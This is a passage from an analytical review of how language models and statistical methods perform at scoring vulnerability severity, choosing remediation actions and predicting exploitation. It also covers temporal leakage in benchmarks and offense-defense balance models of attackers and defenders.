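Scoring severity is the easiest of these tasks because the vulnerability's description often contains the answer. In CVSS version 3.1, a fixed formula calculates the base score from eight metrics, so a model only has to choose a value for each metric from two to four options. The metrics include whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs to log in first, and how much confidential data an attack would expose.

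Sanvito and colleagues tested this on more than 27,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2023 and April 2024. They used 80 per cent for training or as examples and the rest for testing. The table gives selected results, with the average error in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Method | Metrics correct | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most severe value | 59.5% | 2.84 |
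| GPT-4o, prompt alone | 75.7% | 1.32 |
| o3-mini, prompt alone | 84.6% | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o with 24 similar examples | 91.5% | 0.61 |
| CVEDrill, a small fine-tuned model | 92.9% | 0.55 |

Giving GPT-4o examples halved its error, but CVEDrill's error was still slightly lower. CVEDrill has only 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Llama model in the same test had 70 billion, and its error was 0.67. A team with plenty of labelled data therefore has little reason to use a large model for this task. The large models' results were similar for scores published after their training data ended, so they were probably not just repeating memorized answers.

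Large models are more competitive when labelled data is scarce. With only about 2,100 vulnerabilities for training and testing, CVEDrill's error in the final score rose to 0.87, while GPT-4o's was 0.66. But ModernBERT, another small fine-tuned model, did about as well as GPT-4o, with an error of 0.63. Sanvito and colleagues also built a hybrid that used the best method for each metric, and they call its results the best overall. It got 92.2 per cent of metrics right, against 92.1 per cent for ModernBERT, but its error was higher, at 0.68.

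If errors were independent, a model that gets 92.9 per cent of metrics right would get all eight right for only about 55 per cent of vulnerabilities (0.929⁸). The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster among vulnerabilities with the vaguest descriptions. Even a small error can matter if it moves a score across a threshold such as 7.0 or 9.0.

Almost no labelled data existed for the newer CVSS 4.0, so Sanvito and colleagues could test only prompting, on 38 examples from FIRST. A detailed prompt to o3-mini got the most metrics right, 78 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a baseline that always chose the most severe value. However, its average error in the final score was 2.10, hardly better than that baseline's 2.31. A DeepSeek model got fewer metrics right, 74 per cent, but its average error was only 1.18. The formula gives some metrics more weight than others, so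 the error depends on which ones a model gets wrong. With only 38 examples, the ranking of the models could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring from early reports and from code

People often discuss a flaw in public before it has a CVE number or a standard description. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, tried to predict CVSS scores from these early bug reports and mailing-list messages. A small model trained on NVD descriptions had an average error of 0.89 on such descriptions but 1.31 on early reports, which are incomplete and full of irrelevant detail.

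Their own system, VPre, first discards reports and sentences unrelated to security. A language model then predicts the four metrics whose evidence is usually scattered through the report, such as whether the attacker needs to log in. The other four, such as the effect on confidential data, depend more on particular words, so a small fine-tuned model predicts them. On 851 reports set aside for testing, VPre's average error was 0.72, which is 45 per cent lower than the older model's. Some of the improvement probably came from training VPre on early reports, which the older model's training data lacked.

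The early reports appeared an average of 38 days before the official scores, so VPre could have given defenders an estimate more than a month sooner. Ma and colleagues calculated this lead from the dates and did not run the system live. They tested its filter on a realistic mixture, with about 38 irrelevant reports for each real vulnerability. The filter found nearly all the real vulnerabilities, and 98 per cent of the reports it selected described real ones. Since the reports are public, attackers could use a similar filter to find flaws that have no fix yet.

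Companies may also want to score flaws in their own code without sending it to an outside provider. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a case study with Cisco, tested how well models predict the CVSS score from a fragment of C or C++ code 50 to 300 characters long. GPT-4o mini, given three examples, did best, with a mean squared error of 3.08. That is hardly better than guessing the average score every time, which would have given an error of about 3.20, the square of the true scores' standard deviation of 1.79.

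The models that a company could run on its own computers all did worse than a constant guess, and the best of them had an error of 4.90. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues nevertheless recommend one of them, the smaller CodeLlama model, as a practical option with an error of around 7. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had errors between 32 and 38. Answering 0 every time would have given an error of about 40, so there may have been a fault in how the model gave its answers or how the researchers' program extracted them. The study is weak evidence about the models' ability in any case, because a fragment of 300 characters rarely shows how an attacker could reach the flaw or what data is at risk.

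### Why matching a published score is not better judgement

In these tests, the correct answer is the published score, which a human analyst usually chose after reading much the same text as the model is given. A model that matches every published score therefore repeats the analysts' mistakes, and correcting those mistakes would lower its measured accuracy. Ullah and colleagues conclude that high accuracy mostly shows that models can learn the structure of the scores.

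Published scores also differ between sources. *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches* (Miranda et al., 2025) found that the NVD often gave every vulnerability in a published batch the same score, while the organisations that issued the CVE numbers varied the scores by context. A model that has learned to imitate one source will therefore seem to make mistakes when tested against the other.

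The backtests of EPSS showed that CVSS scores are a poor guide to what attackers will do, so a language model that reproduced them perfectly would be too. Automatic scoring is still useful for filling in missing scores, because EPSS and many organisations' patching rules rely on CVSS.

NIST's change increases the need for automatic scores but makes them harder to check. The NVD will produce fewer independent scores, mostly for exploited flaws or important software. Developers who train or test a model on newer records will have to rely on this unrepresentative sample or on scores from the issuing organisations.

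### Choosing an action

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer the four questions in CISA's version of SSVC: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, how much technical damage it would do, and how badly an attack would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. The decision tree then converted the answers into Track, Track*, Attend or Act. The researchers tested four inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1) on 384 vulnerabilities, using 12 prompting techniques and three imaginary organisations. They ran each query three times, making 165,888 queries in all.

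They measured the answers to each question by the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Gemini had the best result on every question: 0.79 on exploitation, 0.66 on automation, 0.65 on technical impact and 0.43 on mission impact. Prompts with worked examples generally did best. Exploitation may have been easiest because the models received information on whether exploits existed. The exploitation question was about what attackers were already doing, so a good score on it does not show that a model can predict attacks.

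The low score on mission impact is partly due to how Al Haddad and colleagues set up the test. CISA's data has no reference answers for this question, because the answer depends on the organisation. They therefore rated the impact of every flaw as high at a power plant, medium at a supermarket and low at a leisure centre. If a model judged that a minor flaw would do a power plant little harm, they marked it wrong, although a real operator might agree with the model.

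The models' final decisions agreed poorly with the reference decisions. For the power plant, Cohen's kappa was between 0.06 and 0.10, barely better than chance. DeepSeek did somewhat better on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

Moderate results on four questions can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a model had a 79, 66, 65 and 43 per cent chance of answering the four questions correctly, using F1 scores as approximate probabilities, and that its errors were independent. It would answer all four correctly for about 15 per cent of vulnerabilities (0.79 × 0.66 × 0.65 × 0.43). Some errors are harmless because several branches of the tree lead to the same action. Gemini, the most accurate model, made the right decision in about 54 per cent of its queries across the three organisations.

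A figure of 54 per cent sounds much better than a kappa of 0.10, but kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Most of the reference decisions were Track, so a model that often chooses Track will often match them by chance. For example, if chance alone produced 50 per cent agreement, 54 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.04 ÷ 0.50, or 0.08.

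All four models recommended actions that were too urgent more often than actions that were too mild. Gemini made about 22,200 correct decisions and 11,900 that were too urgent, while each of the other three made more decisions that were too urgent than correct ones. This is partly because Track is the least urgent action, so any mistake about a vulnerability that belongs there is too urgent. But the other three models also recommended Attend and Act far more often than the reference did, sometimes more often than Track and Track* combined. A team that followed such advice would have a long list of urgent repairs and little help prioritizing them.

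### Predicting attacks

Exploitation is harder to predict than severity because it depends on attackers' decisions, which a vulnerability's description does not reveal. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* reports a test on 50,000 vulnerabilities. The company gave each CVE record to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 and asked for the probability that attackers would exploit the vulnerability in the next 30 days. The table shows the coverage from fixing the top 10 per cent of each ranking.

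| Method | Coverage at 10% effort |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | about 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 35% |
| EPSS | 80% |
| Empirical Security's own commercial model | 95% |

The language models' efficiency fell sharply beyond about 15 per cent coverage. Empirical Security suggests that they did reasonably well when public information about known exploitation was available, but had little information to use for the remaining vulnerabilities. They also assigned only a few different probabilities, which left many vulnerabilities tied and prevented a team from fine-tuning how many to fix.

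The company has a conflict of interest here too, because it sells the model that ranked first, but it published the program and the scores, so others can check them. It stratified the sample by EPSS score and by whether attacks had occurred, rather than drawing it at random, so the mix of vulnerabilities may differ from the one a security team faces. The figure for EPSS is in line with the version 4 backtest, but it is hard to tell how the sampling affected the language models' results.

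The most important limitation is that the language models saw only CVE data, while EPSS also draws on web mentions, exploit code and years of attack records. The comparison is fair for a team deciding whether to replace EPSS with an ordinary chatbot, and EPSS is clearly the better choice there. But it does not show that language models are unsuited to the task. A developer could fine-tune a language model on the same attack records and make it a predictive model too, so Empirical Security's argument that "prediction requires predictive modeling" does not rule out language models. The three models in the test are also old, and Gemini 2.5's lead over the other two suggests that the choice of model matters.

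Empirical Security also argues that language models cost too much, but their low coverage is a much better reason to prefer EPSS. Running all three models on the 50,000 vulnerabilities cost $2,400, or 4.8 cents per vulnerability. The company calculated that rescoring 250,000 vulnerabilities every hour would cost $288,000 a day. Few teams would need to do this, since most records do not change from one hour to the next and EPSS publishes new scores only daily. Scoring each of the 16,949 CVE records published in October 2026 once, with all three models at the same price, would cost about $814. As those scores went out of date, a team could rescore only the vulnerabilities with new information.

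*POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them more information. For each vulnerability, the system collects advisories, published exploits, KEV listings and reports of attacks, and sorts them by date. The model then estimates the severity and the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. With GPT-5, POLAR's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.45 for a ranking by AutoCVSS severity scores. On this scale, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

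However, the reference figures for the chance of exploitation were EPSS's own scores, so POLAR could do no better than copy EPSS and would have scored worse for predicting an attack that EPSS had missed. The comparison with AutoCVSS is also uneven, since AutoCVSS does not estimate the chance of exploitation. The data included about 800 vulnerabilities from the KEV catalogue, so Tang and colleagues could have tested whether POLAR raised its estimates before CISA listed them.

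POLAR was also less accurate at predicting sudden changes, which defenders most need to know about. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it predicted the direction correctly 90 per cent of the time when the likelihood of exploitation was rising or falling gradually, but only 61 per cent of the time when the change was abrupt. The figure for abrupt changes was still 14 percentage points higher than for Gemini without POLAR.

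Neither test shows how well a current model would do with all the information that EPSS has. To find out, researchers would need to give the model and EPSS the same information and compare their predictions with attacks recorded afterwards.

### Gaps across 23 studies

Ullah and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 23 studies they reviewed, including AutoCVSS and POLAR. Models did best when there were few possible answers, as with severity, and worse when they had to forecast attacks or rank vulnerabilities. Few studies checked whether predicted probabilities were calibrated. Only seven of the 23 made their code, data or prompts public, so outsiders cannot repeat most of the experiments.

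The review is more reliable for its overview of the field than for its accounts of individual results. One person screened the studies, and the review relied on abstracts for some of them. AutoCVSS got its best result from prompting alone by asking o3-mini for all eight metrics at once, but the review reports that it agreed better with published scores when it handled one metric at a time.

None of the 23 studies measured whether analysts make better decisions with a model's help. Benchmarks of the model alone cannot measure this, because an analyst may catch the model's mistakes or may accept a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Ullah and colleagues recommend an experiment that measures whether the models' explanations change analysts' triage decisions and how far analysts trust them.

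## Tests that use only what was known at the time

Many benchmarks use vulnerability records as they stood when the researchers downloaded them, often years after publication. This matters little for severity scoring, but it can invalidate a test of attack prediction, because the records may already mention the attacks the model is meant to predict. Several groups have therefore built tests that give a model only what was public on a chosen date. In the two that compared language models with simpler methods, logistic regression did best, although the language models were small. The best published result comes from a system called ThreatLens, but the way the researchers sampled vulnerabilities makes it look much stronger than it would in practice.

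### How later information gives away the answer

Suppose a CVE record published in March describes a flaw in a mail server. Criminals exploit the flaw in May, and in June someone adds "exploited in the wild" to the description. If a researcher then gives a model the updated record and asks whether attackers will exploit the flaw, the prompt already contains the answer. This is temporal leakage, which means testing a prediction with information that did not exist when the prediction would have been made.

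A less obvious form of leakage comes from severity scores added after disclosure. Iannone, Sellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Early and Realistic Exploitability Prediction of Just-Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities*, found that for vulnerabilities published before 2021, the first CVSS version 3 score arrived an average of 69 days after disclosure, yet many studies used such scores in predictions supposedly made at disclosure. Labels can also leak later information. If the first exploit for a 2003 vulnerability appeared in 2006, a model trained as if in December 2005 has to treat that vulnerability as unexploited.

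A language model's training data may also have included accounts of the attack, a problem called memorisation. Deleting the June addition from the record prevents leakage but does not fix memorisation, because the answer is already in the model. Researchers can prevent memorisation by testing on vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ends, although the prompt could still contain later news.

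To prevent leakage, researchers reconstruct dated snapshots of what was public about each vulnerability. They train the model on earlier snapshots, test it on later ones, and use only the labels known at the time of training. They also keep any vulnerability from appearing in both the training and test sets, since the same flaw can appear in many weekly snapshots and the model might recognise it.

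Testing a model with information that was not available at the time can make it look much better than it is. Iannone and colleagues describe an early study by Bozorgi and colleagues in which a model was right about 90 per cent of the time when the researchers split the vulnerabilities at random into training and test sets, but about 75 per cent when they trained it on earlier vulnerabilities and tested it on later ones.

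*Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study ranked 12,012 vulnerabilities, 457 of which were in the KEV catalogue, and measured coverage, the share of future exploited vulnerabilities that appeared in the top 50. Coverage was 4.4 per cent with a random split and undated evidence, but 0.5 per cent with a split by date and only the evidence available at the time, a drop by a factor of 8.5. But 0.5 per cent of at most 457 vulnerabilities is only one or two, about as many as 50 random picks would find. The paper's main system reached 2.6 per cent under the strict rules, and relative to that figure the leaky test inflated coverage by a factor of only 1.7. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that leakage inflates results, but not that it does so by a factor of 8.5.

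The main system limits computation by reading only a few documents about each vulnerability. A language encoder (a model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning) selects them for their similarity to the vulnerability's description. Coverage was 2.6 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for a ranking by severity, a difference of at most seven or eight vulnerabilities. Two documents per vulnerability gave nearly all of the benefit. Using a slower model to sort the documents again by relevance reduced coverage to 1.6 per cent. Alpay and Alpay suggest that the most relevant documents tend to repeat the description and contain little about exploitation, though with so few cases the drop could be chance. Adding EPSS scores gave the best result, 6.8 per cent, but Alpay and Alpay left the scores out of the main system because they considered them too close to the answer. An EPSS score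 from the decision date would be fair evidence, since anyone could have read it then.

### Predicting on the day of disclosure

Iannone and colleagues tested how well a model can predict exploits from the first public information about a vulnerability. They recovered the original descriptions from the NVD's change history and added online discussions that predated the disclosure. They counted a vulnerability as exploitable if code to exploit it later appeared in Exploit Database, a public collection, whether or not anyone used the code in an attack. They tried 72 combinations of six learning methods, four ways of turning text into numbers and three ways of handling the shortage of exploitable examples. They trained and tested each combination 22 times, each time using data up to a later date.

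The best setting used logistic regression on word frequencies. Its average F1 score, weighted toward later rounds, was 0.49, compared with 0.37 for always answering "exploitable". The models' scores rose to 0.97 in the twelfth round but fell below 0.16 in the last.

Much of this swing comes from the base rate. If a share b of the test vulnerabilities is exploitable, always answering "exploitable" gets an F1 score of 2b ÷ (1 + b). In the twelfth round b was over 95 per cent, so this rule would have scored about 0.97, as high as the best models. In the last round b was 5 per cent, and the rule would have scored about 0.10. But the models also got worse at telling exploitable vulnerabilities from the rest. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best score fell from over 0.60 in the fifteenth round to 0.12 in the last.

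Missing labels may explain part of this decline. Exploit Database gained fewer than 7,500 exploits between 2011 and 2020, half as many as in the previous decade, while the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled. Some of the models' apparent false alarms may therefore be vulnerabilities with real exploits that the database lacks. But the researchers' cleaning rule probably made the test too easy. It removed vulnerabilities from the last 532 days of each round if they had no exploit yet, since one might still appear, but kept those that already had one. This raised the share of vulnerabilities with exploits above what a security team would face.

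Iannone and colleagues trained five small language models related to BERT. The models almost always predicted "not exploitable", and none had an average F1 score above 0.01. These results are weak evidence about today's large models. The training also didn't correct for the shortage of exploitable examples, which makes a model more likely to give the more common answer every time.

### Waiting for more evidence

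Predictions improve if a model can wait a few days. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Report*, developed a score called Expected Exploitability, which estimates the chance that someone will write a functional exploit, or code that achieves the flaw's full effect. It does not predict attacks, which also depend on what attackers want and how quickly defenders patch. A neural network recalculates the score as write-ups and proof-of-concept code appear. Proof-of-concept code triggers the flaw but often only crashes the program. The complexity and wording of this code predicted a functional exploit much better than its existence alone, which was a poor predictor.

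The researchers collected 103,137 vulnerabilities and tested the network on those disclosed from January 2010 to March 2020, retraining it every six months on earlier data. Thirty days after disclosure, it flagged 60 per cent of the exploitable vulnerabilities, and 86 per cent of those it flagged were exploitable. The second figure was 49 per cent for the best earlier method, retrained for the same task. About 31 per cent of the whole collection had functional exploits, a much higher base rate than for attacks. Most of the improvement after disclosure came within ten days. On the day of disclosure, a typical vulnerability without an exploit ranked above 44 per cent of those with one, but ten days later this had fallen to 14 per cent.

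Some of this success may come from recognising exploits that already existed. Of the vulnerabilities with proof-of-concept code in Ruby, 92 per cent counted as exploitable, because much of that code came from Metasploit, a toolkit of working exploits that also supplied some of the labels. Suciu and colleagues could date only about 10 per cent of the functional exploits, so for most they could not check whether the prediction came first. They did have dates for 924 exploits from the test period, which provide cleaner evidence of foresight, though the effect is modest. The score on the day of disclosure distinguished exploits that would appear within a given number of days, up to 30, from later ones, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.68 (guessing gets 0.5).

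The study also measured the harm from gaps in exploit records. When the researchers hid every exploit for one common type of web flaw during training, efficiency at 80 per cent coverage fell from 83 to 58 per cent. Giving the model a rough estimate of how many exploits were missing raised efficiency to 75 per cent. Data from the KEV catalogue and network sensors have similar gaps, but developers who train models on them seldom know how large the gaps are.

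### ThreatLens

Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues (*ThreatLens*, 2026) applied the rules against leakage to predicting which vulnerabilities would enter the KEV catalogue. They built 269,331 snapshots of 158,217 vulnerabilities, at weekly dates from October 2021 to March 2026. Each snapshot contains what was public about one vulnerability by the snapshot's date, including its description, its EPSS score, security advisories and published exploit code. They took no snapshots of vulnerabilities already in the catalogue. A snapshot is positive if CISA added the vulnerability to the catalogue within the next 30 days, and negative otherwise.

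The researchers compared three ways of ranking each week's vulnerabilities. The first, a neural text ranker, passes the snapshot's text through a language encoder and then a small network that gives it a score. In training, it sees one positive and one negative snapshot from the same week, with scores s⁺ and s⁻, and tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability that the positive snapshot belongs first. If the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the positive snapshot is ahead by 2 points, the loss is 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. The model therefore learns to put the right vulnerability first without needing to estimate the probability of exploitation.

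The second ranker is logistic regression on a table of features, such as the EPSS score, the number of advisories and the vulnerability's age. The third is a simple text matcher that gives weight to distinctive words and word pairs. The test set had 11,779 later snapshots, 295 of them positive, and shared no vulnerabilities with the training data. The table shows the share of future KEV entries in each week's top 20 and top 50, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

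| Method | In top 20 | In top 50 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 19.3% | 42.4% | 0.065 |
| EPSS | 24.7% | 36.9% | 0.080 |
| Simple text matching | 61.7% | 76.3% | 0.438 |
| Neural text ranker | 75.6% | 92.2% | 0.571 |
| Logistic regression | 80.0% | 95.9% | 0.708 |

The language encoder performed better than simple text matching but worse than logistic regression on every measure. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder, because the encoder took text as input while the regression used a table of features. Still, the best result here came from a model that runs on an ordinary laptop. Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from assembling properly dated evidence. The regression also worked without EPSS, still placing 77.3 per cent of future entries in the top 20.

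The regression also gave useful warning, placing 90 of 92 future KEV entries in the top 50 before CISA listed them, with a median lead of 25 days. EPSS placed 25 of the 92 in the top 50. The regression ranked a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint ninth on 16 February 2026, 30 days before the listing, when EPSS ranked it 166th. But in a second test on 1,264 KEV entries, the regression caught only 55.5 per cent, even though that test should have been easier because the models could learn from later cases. The 92 recent entries may therefore have been unusually easy to predict.

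Some leakage probably remains. The researchers removed the NVD fields most likely to give away the answer, but they did not reconstruct old versions of the records. They also dated Metasploit's exploits by when the flaw became public, so a snapshot may include an exploit written only after attacks began. The number of public exploits was among the regression's most influential features, and the paper does not report a test without it.

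### From a pool of 510 to 300,000 vulnerabilities

The figure of 80 per cent in the top 20 comes from a reduced pool, because Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues limited the work by keeping all the positives but sampling only 50 negatives for each one. The median weekly pool had 510 vulnerabilities, 10 of them positive. A real team would have to rank all the eligible vulnerabilities, about 300,000, so the figure does not mean that it could review 20 a week and catch most future KEV entries.

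Suppose the model's top 20 in such a pool include 8 of the 10 positives. The other 12 are wrongly selected, which is 2.4 per cent of the 500 negatives. If the team applied the same score threshold to 300,000 vulnerabilities, the model would wrongly select about 7,200, and efficiency would fall from 40 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

That would still be a good ranking, with 80 per cent coverage for 2.4 per cent effort, and many of the 7,200 would probably be the same from week to week. But for 8 of the top 20 to be correct in the full list, the model could wrongly select only 12 of 300,000 vulnerabilities, or 1 in 25,000. The test set had about 11,500 negatives, too few to measure such a low error rate. The researchers could measure it by ranking every eligible vulnerability for a few weeks.

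The paper also lacks a baseline that ranks the newest vulnerabilities first. The sampled negatives come from decades of old records, so part of the models' lead may come from favouring recent flaws, which is much easier than picking out the dangerous ones among this month's disclosures.

The comparison with EPSS is also unfair because Jacobs and colleagues designed EPSS to predict exploitation in the wild, not CISA's decisions, while ThreatLens learned from past KEV entries. The median KEV entry came 639 days after publication, and the listing date does not show when attacks began. ThreatLens could therefore be useful to an agency that must act on KEV entries, but the test does not show that it predicts attacks three times as well as EPSS.

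### Vulnerabilities newer than the model

Giving a language model only the evidence available at the time does not prevent it from recalling an attack from its training data. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, looked for signs of such recall in three of the four older models from their SSVC prompting study, leaving out DeepSeek R1. The models again answered SSVC's four questions about 384 vulnerabilities. Half of the vulnerabilities dated from before August 2023, a period covered by the training data of all three models, and half from after 1 November 2023, when the training data for all three had ended.

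The models did slightly better on the newer group, with an average F1 score of 0.437 against 0.393 for the older one. If they had relied on memory, they should have done better on the older group. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 13 (p = 0.075), but that calculation treats the 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent results, although they all rest on the same 384 vulnerabilities.

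Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the training data contained outdated and conflicting reports about the older vulnerabilities, which confused the models. This is possible, but they could not inspect the training data to check. A simpler explanation is that the two groups contained different cases. F1 scores depend on how common each answer is, which the paper does not report for either group. Ullah and colleagues also read the result as a sign of differences in the records.

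The scores for individual questions support the simpler explanation. Outdated reports should cause the most confusion about whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, which changes over time, and the least about its technical impact, which rarely changes. But averaged over all models and prompts, scores improved by about the same amount for both, from 0.29 to 0.37 for exploitation and from 0.53 to 0.61 for technical impact. The researchers assigned the reference answers for mission impact themselves, so the mix of answers was identical in both groups, and the average score fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28. This last result is not conclusive, since old reports about a flaw would have little effect on a question that is mostly about the organisation.

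The study does not show that memorisation is harmless either, because it tested small models whose prompts already contained much of the relevant evidence. A larger model asked to "predict" whether attackers will exploit a famous flaw from 2021 could reproduce the outcome from its training data.

None of these studies tested a large language model on predicting attacks using only the evidence available at the time. Ullah and colleagues call for a public benchmark that splits vulnerabilities by date and counts exploitation over a fixed period. But such a benchmark would go out of date as new models trained on the answers, and a model with web access could look them up. A live test, in which researchers record the predictions before the attacks happen, would avoid both problems.

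## What theory says about who gains

Predicting which flaws attackers will exploit helps defenders only if operators install the fixes before the attacks. Who gains from AI thus depends on how fast each side works, but also on how many flaws there are and how often both sides find the same ones. Security researchers debated these questions long before language models could find bugs, and their arguments are a guide to what to measure now.

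### What a shift in the balance would mean

The offense-defense balance compares the harm attackers can do for a given effort with what it costs defenders to prevent that harm. One can measure a shift by the total annual harm from attacks, an attacker's cost per successful attack, or a defender's cost per prevented attack. A shift can favor attackers on one measure and defenders on another. If AI halves the cost of an attack but cuts the cost of preventing one by 90 per cent, total harm may fall because defenders can afford to stop many more attacks.

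Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define the balance with a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after spending A against a defender who has spent D. They measure the balance in two ways. The first is the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a fixed level of success. If attackers need $3 million to break through a $1 million defence, the result is 1/3, and a higher number would mean easier attacks. The second is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of spending, such as one to one.

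Either number can change when both sides double their spending, so a tool that both sides have may still shift the balance. It may also save one side more time than the other. A model that can write an exploit or a patch in an hour could remove most of an attacker's delay, but defenders would still need as long as before to test and install the patch.

### A race between exploit and fix

Suppose that a flaw has just become public and that attackers will eventually exploit it. Exploits arrive at rate a and the operator installs the fix at rate b, where a rate of 1/30 means an average wait of 30 days. If the two waits are independent, and each is equally likely to end on any day that it is still running, then:

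chance that the exploit comes first = a ÷ (a + b)

The table uses invented waiting times for illustration. Exposure is the average number of days per flaw when an exploit exists but the operator has not installed the fix.

| Case | Average time to exploit | Average time to fix | Exploit comes first | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds | 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 15 days |
| Faster exploits | 3 days | 30 days | 91% | 27 days |
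| Faster exploits and fixes | 3 days | 3 days | 50% | 1.5 days |
| Faster exploits, with triage | 3 days | 3 days for 80% of flaws, 30 days for the rest | 58% | 7 days |

When exploits arrive ten times faster, the chance that one arrives before the fix rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If fixes also arrive ten times faster, the chance returns to 50 per cent, but exposure falls to a tenth of its original level. Measured by exposure, equal gains in speed would favour defenders unless the number of flaws also rose tenfold or attackers could do all their damage within a day.

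In the last row, the team can't fix everything in three days, but it does fix its highest-ranked flaws in that time, including 80 per cent of the ones that attackers exploit. The attackers' chance is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 91%, or 58 per cent. Exposure is less than half of what it was before exploits became faster, so good prediction can make up for a large loss of speed.

Coverage of 80 per cent is optimistic for new flaws, though. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 test, EPSS reached only 40 per cent, which would give the attackers a 75 per cent chance. Coverage would also fall if attackers chose flaws that defenders rank low.

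The model understates the risk to operators because it leaves out zero-days, which have no fix to install when the attack begins. It overstates the risk in other respects, because operators sometimes detect an attack and stop it before it does damage. Attackers also have limited staff, so an exploit may exist for months before anyone uses it against a particular company. Limited staff will protect operators less if AI lets a small group attack many targets at once.

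To find out which row is closest to reality, researchers would need both the time to the first attack and the time to patch installation for the same set of flaws. Attackers are gaining if the time to attack shrinks by a larger factor than the time to installation.

### When both sides search harder

The race begins when a flaw becomes public. For flaws that are still unknown, Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a different model. A system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the ones that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is:

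A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws, where finding one flaw takes one unit of effort.

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero-days the attacker gets | Attacker's effort per zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | – |

If software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10, the attacker has on average 9 that the defender missed. As both sides search more, the attacker gets more of these zero-days until each side has found half of the flaws. After that, further searching leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found it in a model of invasions too, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can cover the whole border.

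Who gains in the early stage depends on the measure. The attacker's total rises from 9 to 25, but the effort per zero-day also rises, from 1.1 to 2. When the defender searches harder, each zero-day always takes the attacker more effort to find. Attackers gain at first only because their own extra searching more than makes up for this.

Counting zero-days may also be the wrong measure if an attacker needs only one. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, describes an argument by Ross Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers, because finding one is easier than finding all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a striking example of this. If both sides have found 99 of the 100 flaws, there is still a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has the one that the defender missed. A spy agency looking for a single way in would therefore lose little until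 the defender's search was complete, while criminals who need a steady supply of flaws would suffer much earlier. (Many attacks need several flaws in combination, which makes the spy agency's task harder than this suggests.)

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. They also count a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which is unrealistic for a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports. If maintainers fix only half of what defenders find, the attacker can use A × (N − D/2) ÷ N flaws, where A and D are the numbers found by the attacker and defender, and N is the total. This number keeps rising as both sides search, and reaches 50 when both have found all 100 flaws, so more searching never starts to favour defenders in this version. With slow repair, better tools for finding flaws could leave defenders worse off even in the long run.

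Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated tools for finding flaws ambiguous. More searching may favour attackers at first, but if both sides use similar tools, the flaws they find will overlap more, which favours defenders. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than developers introduce new ones.

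Defenders can estimate how close they are to that point by having two teams search the same code independently. If each team finds 50 flaws and 25 are the same, the total is probably around 100 (50 × 50 ÷ 25). If only 5 are the same, it is probably around 500. Teams with similar tools would find more of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. A large overlap between teams with very different tools would be good evidence that defenders are past the halfway point.

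### Whether fixing flaws uses up the supply

Defenders can find most of the flaws only if the supply is limited. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Schneier (2014) framed the question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Every fix makes software noticeably safer if they are sparse, but if they are plentiful, as Schneier thought they were, an attacker who loses one can easily find another. The security expert Dan Geer, quoted by the trade publication OODA Loop, similarly argued that removing one flaw of six is a real improvement, but removing one of six thousand makes no detectable difference. AI weakens Geer's argument because it can find flaws in bulk, and removing three thousand of the six thousand would make a difference.

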